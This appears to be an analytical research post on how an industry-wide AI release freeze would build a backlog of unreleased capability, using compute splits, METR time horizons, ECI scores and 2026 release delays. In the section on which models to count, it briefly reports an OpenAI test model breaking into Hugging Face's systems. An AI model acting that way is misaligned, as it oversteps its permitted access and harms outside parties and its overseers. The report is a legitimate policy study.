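A company divides its chips between research and customers, so fewer new customers could leave more chips for research. In the available figures, research, including training, takes the larger share. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI gives $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research computing (a cost spread over several years) and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models). For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference, based on figures reported close to the end of the year.

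| | Research and training | Serving customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Larsen and Dean's 2026 sample (illustrative) | 68% | 19% |

The sample disclosure also includes 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse and 7% for idle chips.

If a company that split its computing between research and serving customers as Anthropic did in 2025 moved half of its serving capacity to research, its research computing would grow by a third. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model of a lab that pauses, the company would work about 15% faster. Even if it stopped serving customers and moved all of that capacity, it would work only 29% faster.

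Half is probably too much, because people would keep using the models already on sale during a freeze. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, seems to be growing much faster than supply. If so, a company could sell almost any computing capacity it kept on its older models, and it would need the income. A freeze would mainly free the capacity that would have gone to new users attracted by new models. A speed-up of 5% to 10% from this freed capacity seems more likely than 15%.

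Larsen and Dean want companies to cut capabilities research from 64% of their computing power to 19% and to raise the share for customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A release freeze on its own gives companies an incentive to do the opposite and shift chips from customers to capabilities research.

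A release freeze might also free researchers from product work. Stein-Perlman considers a similar idea, that limits on training might shift effort from models to products, and guesses that labs don't trade the two off very much.

### AI-assisted research

The models in a backlog also help to build its next members. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). For capabilities more broadly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3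 to 3 times, and says that AI doing research probably explains most of the acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then AI already contributes at least a quarter of Anthropic's current progress. This estimate is shaky because METR had no decisive evidence about the cause, according to EconoTimes, and METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But it suggests that a substantial part of the internal frontier's speed comes from models that researchers can use as soon as they work, even during a release freeze.

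Under a training moratorium, companies would be stuck with their old models. Some proposals would have a similar effect without stopping training. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a "freeze" as a capability level above which companies may not use models for AI research. The "uniform" version bars outside use as well. Under a uniform freeze, companies could still train stronger models but couldn't use them to build their successors, so the backlog would grow more slowly than under an ordinary release freeze.

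The speed-up from AI research would happen without a freeze too, but it makes the backlog larger because companies now make more internal progress in twelve months than they used to. If the pace rises steadily over a one-year freeze from its present level to twice that, companies build up as much progress as 18 months would bring at today's pace. For a freeze of that length, the speed-up seems to increase the backlog more than lost sales and data reduce it.

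### Rivals outside the freeze

Some companies improve their models through distillation, training them on the outputs of a stronger model. A freeze gives these companies nothing new to copy. According to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 29, 2026* (2026), the short delay to releases that month deprived overseas labs of a month of distillation. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for slowing American development, which it says would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil from, and weaker models and algorithms to steal. Only the distillation point applies to a release freeze, since the stronger models would still exist inside American companies, where they could still be stolen.

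Rivals outside the freeze also affect the backlog directly, because their models count towards the public frontier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Suppose a year-long freeze binds every leading closed developer but not open-weight developers. If the open-weight developers keep up their usual pace, they reach the frozen frontier after four months and are eight months beyond it when the freeze ends. The backlog is then four months instead of twelve. If the lack of new closed-model outputs to copy halves their pace, they end up two months beyond the frozen frontier, and the backlog is ten months.

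Epoch also gives the average gap as 8 ECI points, which is nearly seven months at the frontier's long-run rate. If the open-weight models started seven months behind and advanced at full pace, the backlog would be seven months. At half pace, they wouldn't reach the frozen frontier at all. So a freeze with incomplete coverage could build a much smaller backlog, depending on how much outsiders rely on distillation. Such a freeze would also make Ball's warning about revenue more serious, because customers who wanted something better than last year's model could get it elsewhere.

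### A twelve-month freeze in numbers

The following illustrative example assumes that every company obeys the freeze, that internal progress continues at its recent speed, and that the usual testing lag is three months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Over twelve months that gives a factor of

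$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. If the freeze began at that level, the longest horizon available to the public would jump in a single day from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. If companies skipped the testing lag, the jump would cover fifteen months of progress and lengthen the horizon about 18-fold.

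The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If lost revenue and data slowed the doubling time to 5 months, the twelve-month step would be about 5 times. If AI-assisted research shortened it to 2.4 months, the step would be 32 times. The slower figure is close to METR's older estimates. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days with its updated task set and 165 days with the original one, which would give yearly steps of about 7 and 5 times. Using that update, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

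On the ECI, the same freeze would produce a step of 14 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came out in September 2024, up from about 6 points a year before that. A 14-point step is roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3, which scored 147 in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 162 a year later. If general progress were slower or faster in the same proportion as the doubling times, the step would be about 10 or 21 points.

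Time horizon and ECI agree fairly well. According to *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), one doubling of the time horizon used to correspond to about 5 ECI points. At that rate, 14 points is 2.8 doublings, or a 7-fold increase in time horizon, and a 10-fold increase is nearly 17 points. Small backlogs would be hard to detect on either scale. Epoch's 90% interval for a recent frontier model extends about 3 ECI points each way, or two to three months of progress.

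The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a change of up to 10% means the horizon would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

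The practical meaning of a factor of ten is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily each time the length doubles. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold increase from 27 hours would probably be a bigger achievement than the early tenfold increases, which are therefore a poor guide to how such a jump would feel.

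Evidence from inside AI companies suggests a smaller gain in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, horizons calculated from the models' ECI scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would suggest. The tenfold figure is therefore best read as applying to well-defined software tasks. The increase in what people could delegate to AI at work would probably be much smaller.

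### The same year under a training moratorium

Now suppose a government bans large training runs for the same twelve months but does not restrict releases. After the ban, a lab recovers a share $k$ of the lost time, with $k = 1$ in the catch-up model and $k = 0$ in the resumption model. With the same rates of progress, the two policies compare as follows.

| Twelve-month policy | Step, in months of progress | Time horizon | ECI | Lasting delay |
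| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release freeze, usual lag applies | 12 | 10 times | 14 points | None |
| Release freeze, lag skipped | 15 | 18 times | 17.5 points | None |
| Training moratorium, $k = 1$ | 12 | 10 times | 14 points | None |
| Training moratorium, $k = 0.5$ | 6 | 3 times | 7 points | 6 months |
| Training moratorium, $k = 0$ | 0 | No jump | 0 points | 12 months |

Ignoring any skipped testing lag, the freeze produces a jump of $sT$ months and the moratorium a jump of $kT$ months, so the freeze's jump is larger whenever $s$ is greater than $k$. Like a moratorium with nearly full catch-up, a release freeze gives the public a large jump but barely delays the arrival of more capable AI.

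How much the freeze's jump would exceed the moratorium's depends mostly on how strict the moratorium is. Gan's $k$ of a little above one half is for a lab that stops all capabilities research, and a ban on large runs alone would stop less. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI in 2024, spent most of their research compute on work other than the final runs that produced their released models. A lab banned only from large runs could continue most of its experiments and might recover well over half of the lost year. It would still miss out on new models and experience with large runs, which would lower $k$. A $k$ between 0.5 and 0.8 seems reasonable, compared with an $s$ of around 1 or somewhat higher.

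The policies differ more in timing. A company with a finished model can add safeguards and set aside chips during the freeze, then launch on the day it ends. It would probably hurry, because every competitor could launch that day too.

A company coming out of a training moratorium has more chips and better algorithms but no new frontier model. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a lab growing at that rate would have four times as much after a year. To turn the added chips and better algorithms into capability, the company has to do smaller trial runs, often called derisking runs, then do the large run, and then test the result. Digital Applied estimates that a frontier training run takes three to four months, not counting the final stages of training and testing. Even if the company finished every trial run during the moratorium,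 the first new model would reach the public about four and a half to six and a half months after the moratorium ended.

A bigger stock of chips shortens this delay only if the lab settles for catching up partway. With four times as many chips, it could repeat a run of the old size in about a quarter of the time, but the model would be much like the last one, improved only by a year of better algorithms. To use the whole overhang, the lab needs a much larger run than it has ever done, and such a run could fail or disappoint. A government that regretted lifting the training moratorium would have several months to change its mind. After lifting a release freeze, it would have days, and it couldn't recall a model whose weights a company had published for anyone to download.

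Launching a model to everyone requires enough chips to serve them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So a year-long freeze would end with far more capacity to serve new users than it began with. Demand for tokens has been growing faster than supply, though, so companies might still have to ration the new model through high prices or usage limits. Rationing would slightly reduce the jump in capability for ordinary users, and would reduce it much less for large firms that could pay.

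During a release freeze, a few companies have capability that everybody else lacks, whereas during a moratorium nobody has it because the models don't exist. The companies can use their unreleased models to pull further ahead in AI research, though whether that is the more serious danger is a separate dispute. They also come to know the models better, which will help when the freeze ends and public capability jumps, because staff will have worked with each model as it arrived and seen what went wrong. Nora Belrose's fear of an unfamiliar model applies much better to a moratorium, after which a lab might go straight to a model a year ahead of its last one. Stein-Perlman adds that safety research could get most of the benefit of stronger models without a public release, provided labs share the models with safety researchers. But helping society prepare seems to him mostly to require widespread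 deployment, though alarming demonstrations could also help.

Internal testing also leaves gaps. A few thousand employees, most of whom have no wish to cause harm, won't try everything that hundreds of millions of users will. The newest model in a backlog, which a company would most like to sell, also gets the least testing. By the end of a one-year freeze, staff could have spent nine months with the first of four models and only days with the last.

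## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

AI companies have better models than the ones their customers can use, even when nothing prevents a release. In the twelve-month example, this ordinary lead was three months. A longer lead means a wider total gap when a freeze ends. Developers rarely publish the dates needed to measure the lead. Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests it was two to four months, with some signs that it grew late in the year.

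### From GPT-2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but released only a 124-million-parameter version because it was worried about misuse. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, according to OpenAI's account that summer. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to November 5, nine months after the announcement. OpenAI's lead over the public was longer than nine months, because it had finished training the model before announcing it.

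The full model was more than twelve times the size of the first one released, but OpenAI built up to it over three further releases, each two to three times the size of the one before. The last of these raised the credibility score that survey participants gave the model's text only from 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10, OpenAI reported with the final release. By then other developers had released larger models, so the nine months overstate how long the public went without a model of that size.

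The lag for GPT-4 was about seven months. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it in March 2023. In between, staff tested the model, tried to make it misbehave and improved its safeguards. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that the model was available internally for six months. Both figures can be right, since a model fresh from pretraining (the first stage, in which it learns to predict text) usually needs more work before staff can do much with it.

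The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on one remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained the model "9-12 months ago". Willison takes this to mean a period starting around January 2024. Anthropic released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. If Amodei meant the June version, the lag between training and release was two to five months, and if he meant the October one, it was six to nine. The shorter range seems more likely, since the October model was an update and probably shared much of the earlier one's training. But Amodei did not say whether "training" meant pretraining or everything up to the finished product.

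More recent lags seem to be in the same broad range. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

### What insiders learn early

Another approach is to ask how much sooner insiders learn things. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck compares a job at a frontier AI company with a crystal ball that reveals what Buck would otherwise learn some months later. Buck guesses that a ball that saw 2.5 months ahead would be as useful as the job for making AI go well. The AI company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

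Buck thinks insiders' most important advantage is in safety work. They know how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong and how staff fix it. Outsiders know very little about how companies shape a model's character, for instance. Insiders can also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misaligned. Some employees have moderately changed their views on the risk because of what they learned inside, though others say it didn't change their views much.

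Insiders used to know about new model capabilities long before the public did. Besides GPT-4, Buck cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company kept secret for about ten months. That count runs from November 2023, when the project behind o1 (known as Q*) already existed, to the release in September 2024, so it probably includes a lot of development time. Buck believes that competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after testing them, and that staff no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do. The success of ChatGPT seems to have astonished even the people who built it.

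Buck ranks algorithms last. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite worse data and less computing power, which suggests that the leading companies have few decisive secrets. However, distillation makes open developers' algorithms look better than they are. There have also been exceptions, such as the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

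The 2.5 months is therefore a poor substitute for the testing lag. It is an estimate of how much information, much of it about safety, is worth to someone who already talks to AI company staff all the time. Most people would have more to learn. It also leaves out the advantage of using the newest models. Buck's explanation of why the head start shrank matters more here, because a release freeze would remove the competitive pressure that he thinks kept it short.

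*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guessed at the start of April that, at 80% reliability, the best public models had a time horizon of a bit over an hour and the best internal ones a bit under two hours. If horizons at 80% reliability double every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizons now do, the internal models had a capability lead of two to three months. The guess predates the announcement of Mythos Preview. Brinton's comparison of Anthropic's models, which covers most of the year, gave a lead of about four months.

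According to the same post, Anthropic's best public models may have been more useful to engineers than OpenAI's best internal ones. A company can have a stronger model in-house than the one it sells and still be behind the best public model, so its release lag isn't necessarily a lead over everyone outside.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model by announcing what it has done. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American reported that a three-person team had started the project a few months earlier. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that people at frontier labs usually know where capabilities stand months before anyone else, but that this result surprised even many of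 his colleagues.

The public heard about the olympiad model almost as soon as most of OpenAI did, but had to wait much longer to use anything like it. Although GPT-5 was about to launch, Sam Altman said the company did not plan to release that level of capability "for many months", in a statement that Redwood Research quotes. The Decoder reported that the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek later said a "much better version" would come out in the following months. It is hard to say which product first equalled the prototype, so the end of this lag can't be dated exactly. Internal models were still ahead in early 2026, when OpenAI described a physics project in which the public GPT-5.2 proposed a formula and an internal model proved it.

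The wait was much shorter for OpenAI's next major model, Astra. An internal version solved ten open problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) dates the announcement to August 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just under five weeks later, on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The actual lag must have been longer, because OpenAI had to produce and write up the ten proofs before announcing them.

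Anthropic's results on the Riemann hypothesis give an idea of how quickly its unreleased models were improving. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. A little over three months later, in November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude, and published millions of lines of computer-checkable code (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The model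 was again an unreleased research version, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

Radar Digital reported that Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December with agents using an internal version of Gemini 4. The conjecture is about class groups in number theory. Gemini 4 was already public, so it isn't clear how much the internal version added.

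These results are good evidence that strong unreleased models existed by certain dates, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead of public models they were. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that AIs can do work that would take top experts months if the answers are easy to check and the AIs have custom software and a lot of computing power. Formal proofs fit that description well. A model that solves a famous problem with huge resources may be only somewhat better than a public model that nobody has given the same resources. To measure the gap, someone would have to run both models on the same problems with equal resources.

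Companies and their researchers also choose what to announce and when. Alpöge called the timing of the Riemann announcement "horrible" but said he "could not live" if he waited longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). An announcement therefore shows only that a capability existed by that date, not when it first appeared. Companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures, which makes internal models look stronger overall than they are. They can also keep a success secret, which makes the models look weaker.

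The main evidence that the lead grew late in 2026 comes from insiders. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources gave no scores or dates, and people alarmed about a model may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But an OpenAI spokesperson also said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. If they do, the usual delay before release will grow even without a freeze, and a freeze will cause less of the gap that opens during it.

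### Which models and dates to count

Some unreleased models were never meant to be products. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to stay inside OpenAI. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI later called it an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. Counting such prototypes would exaggerate the backlog that a freeze creates. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if staff use it for important work such as AI research, engineering or generating training data. This definition would exclude a prototype that has only been tested, though it might also exclude a finished product that has not yet launched.

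Some models are useful but too expensive to sell widely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and one predicted that companies would keep their largest models and sell cheaper, distilled versions. Selling the originals would be uneconomical and would let rivals distil them too. *My picture of the present in AI* describes Mythos as substantially more expensive to run than earlier models. When a freeze ends, a company might therefore release a smaller version of its best model, which would only partly close the gap between its internal and public models.

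Making a model ready for customers also takes time, which a company might not spend on every prototype during a freeze. Tworek cited the need for "polish" as a reason OpenAI had not yet released its olympiad model. The released product may have better safeguards and behavior than the prototype but less raw ability, or it may be stronger because the company kept training it. In either case, measuring the product's lag from the date of the prototype is misleading.

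The end of the lag can be unclear too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording separate dates for when a model is announced, when it becomes available online, when its weights are released and when a particular group can run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 and made it available online on July 16, 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, so being able to download the weights made little difference to many people.

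### Why the same lag can mean a bigger gap

The capability gap between an internal model and a public one depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag in months. If capability rises by $r$ index points a month, a lag of $L$ months is a gap of $rL$ points. If time horizons double every $d$ months, the internal model's horizon is $2^{L/d}$ times as long as the public one's. When progress speeds up, $r$ rises and $d$ falls, so the gap grows even if the lag stays the same.

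The table converts two lags at the earlier and recent rates of progress (6 and 14 ECI points a year, and threefold and tenfold yearly growth in time horizons):

| Lag | Gap at the earlier pace | Gap at the recent pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.5 ECI points; horizon 1.3 times as long | 3.5 ECI points; horizon 1.8 times as long |
| 7 months | 3.5 ECI points; horizon 1.9 times as long | 8 ECI points; horizon 3.8 times as long |

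By this calculation, a three-month lag today represents about as much progress as GPT-4's seven-month lag did in 2023. Companies could have cut their delays by more than half since then without narrowing the capability gap between their internal models and public ones. Progress also comes in bursts, so the gap at any given time can differ from the average.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) distinguishes calendar distance, measured in days, from generational distance, which depends on how many newer models have come out and how big an advance each was. Two models that are both 200 days old may have been followed by very different numbers of releases. Between June 30 and July 16, 2026, developers released or announced Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, so a delay of just over two weeks could leave an outsider several models behind.

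Buck argues that during an intelligence explosion, having information two months out of date might make much of an outside researcher's work irrelevant, and the public might have its say only after companies had made irreversible decisions. Buck also expects the lag between internal and public models to grow if one company's AIs speed up its research enough to put it safely ahead, because that company would feel less pressure to release anything.

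Disclosures about internal models also go out of date sooner when progress is faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a company that reported only every 90 days could have an internal model with a horizon nearly 1.8 times as long as the last one it reported.

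## What happened when AI releases were delayed in 2026

No government froze AI releases across the industry in 2026, but four releases by Anthropic and OpenAI came late or in stages. Their dates are precise enough to check whether capability jumped afterward. When the longest delay ended, the best public model improved by less than one ECI point, or about three weeks of progress. The best model available from Anthropic improved much more, by about four months of progress. The difference is mostly due to one OpenAI model that went on sale during the delay and had already raised the public best.

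### Four delays

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour check for signs of misalignment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company had never run such a check before putting a model into wide internal use. On April 7 it offered the model to its Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity only, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, and people still disagree about whether it should have. Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9.

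That was 63 days after the limited release and 105 days after internal use began. Since the usual lag seems to be two to four months, some of the 105 days would probably have passed even without a decision to withhold.

On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it under export controls. It also suspended Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the same model was on sale before and after the interruption. But the public had already seen the model, and 19 days is too short for much unreleased capability to build up.

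At the White House's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations from June 26. It released the model generally on July 9.

On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next major model. The company said it would expand testing before any release, slow Astra's development, and pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, so this case is partly a research slowdown as well as a release delay. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". The 27 days between the two dates are only a rough measure of the delay, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date before August 7.

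| Delay | Start | End | Length | Progress at the trend rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, partners only | April 7 | June 9 (as Fable 5) | 63 days | 2.4 ECI points |
| Fable 5, withdrawn | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.6, limited release | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days | 0.5 points |
| Astra, slowed | August 7 | September 3 | 27 days | 1.0 points |

The right-hand column shows why these cases are hard to use as experiments. Even the longest delay covers less progress than the uncertainty in a single score (about 3 points each way), and far less than the 14 points of the year-long freeze in the worked example.

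### The best public model stayed near its trend

Epoch AI compiled a table of ECI scores on September 1, with a straight line fitted to the scores of models that led the index at release. The line is extrapolated after June 9.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Best public model | ECI | Distance from trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | Partners get Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | −1.0 |
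| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | +1.6 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 162.48 | +0.5 |
| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | −0.4 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Fable 5 | 162.48 | −0.3 |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 | 162.48 | −0.6 |
| August 13 | Still no new leader | Fable 5 | 162.48 | −2.0 |

Fable 5 scored 162.48, which is 0.53 points above the trend value for its release date. The comparison is slightly circular because Fable 5 is one of the 13 models that Epoch used to fit the line, but leaving it out would only raise the excess to about 0.7 points. Fable 5 also scored 0.77 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been on sale since April. The 90% intervals overlap, at 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so it isn't clear that Fable 5 was stronger.

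GPT-5.6 did not advance the public frontier. Its strongest version, Sol, scored 161.06, below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Sol scored 2.4 points higher than the standard GPT-5.5 from eleven weeks earlier, less than the 3.0-point gain expected from the trend, so its 13 days of limited release had no visible effect.

Over the summer the public frontier slipped 2 points below its trend. By August 13 no model had overtaken Fable 5 in 65 days, the longest wait for a new leader since March 2025 by a small margin. Astra might have ended the wait sooner if OpenAI had not slowed it down. But in November 2025, before any of these delays, the public frontier was 3.7 points below trend just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The summer gap is therefore within the normal range and can be explained without a delay.

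Epoch compiled its table two days before Astra came out, so the table can't show whether the frontier jumped back up with Astra's release. Later scores aren't fully comparable with those in the table because Epoch has since changed its statistical method, in a report that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 4. Both versions of the index fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but every other model's score can change when Epoch refits the index. By mid-November the top two models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, one from each company.

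Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported on September 9 that Astra and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on a second index, version 4.3 of the firm's Intelligence Index. Both scored 53, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 51, Fable 5 with 50, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 47. Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model.

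Astra's measured gain over Sol depends heavily on the choice of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from version 4.1.1 of the same index, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, a gain of only 0.3 points. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis switched to a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and added a version of AutomationBench, which tests office workflow automation. Astra had made some of its largest gains on these two benchmarks.

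### Bigger steps for each company's own customers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.73, twelve days before it launched Fable 5. For people who used only Anthropic's models, Fable 5 was therefore a gain of 4.75 points, or about four months of progress at the trend rate.

Anthropic's public models had fallen behind. From Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 4.8 in late May, they improved at an annual rate of only about 9 points, and Opus 4.8 was 3.8 points below the trend at release. Much of the improvement in June brought Anthropic's customers level with what OpenAI's customers could already buy.

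The worked model of a release freeze predicts a step of about this size. The trend would have risen by 2.4 points in the 63 days of limited release, and by 4.1 points in the full 105 days since internal use began. This agreement is only limited evidence for the model, because the step is the difference between two uncertain scores. If the errors are independent, the step's 90% interval runs from about 1 point to 8.6 points, equivalent to between less than one month and more than seven months of progress. The true interval may be narrower, since the two AI models were scored on many of the same tests.

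There is also a simpler explanation for the step, which is that Mythos-class models are a bigger and more expensive kind of model than the Opus series. In that case the jump came with the model, and Anthropic's customers would have had it in April if the company had released Mythos Preview then. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, is comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. If Mythos Preview would have scored about the same as Fable 5, the steps can be compared:

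| | Hypothetical release on April 7 | Actual release on June 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step over the best public model | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Step over Anthropic's best public model | 7.5 points | 4.75 points |

By this estimate, the delay made both steps smaller. While Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so public models had already made part of the improvement by June. The estimate ignores any improvement between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which would make the hypothetical April steps somewhat smaller. But an April release would have produced a smaller step at the public frontier than the June release only if Mythos Preview scored more than 3 points below Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description.

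Astra shows a similar difference between a company's own customers and everyone else. The scores below, in per cent, are from OpenAI's launch page.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Gain over Sol | Gain over Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 | 42.2 | 12.0 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 31.4 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 20.6 | 2.1 |
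| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 97.6 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5 | 50.9 | 53.3 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSWE | 72.7 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

On five of these six benchmarks, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was much smaller than its lead over OpenAI's previous model. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, Astra scored 57.2%, below Fable 5.1's 65.0%. OpenAI selected the benchmarks and ran many of the tests itself, so any bias in the table probably favors Astra.

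### Signs of a larger jump

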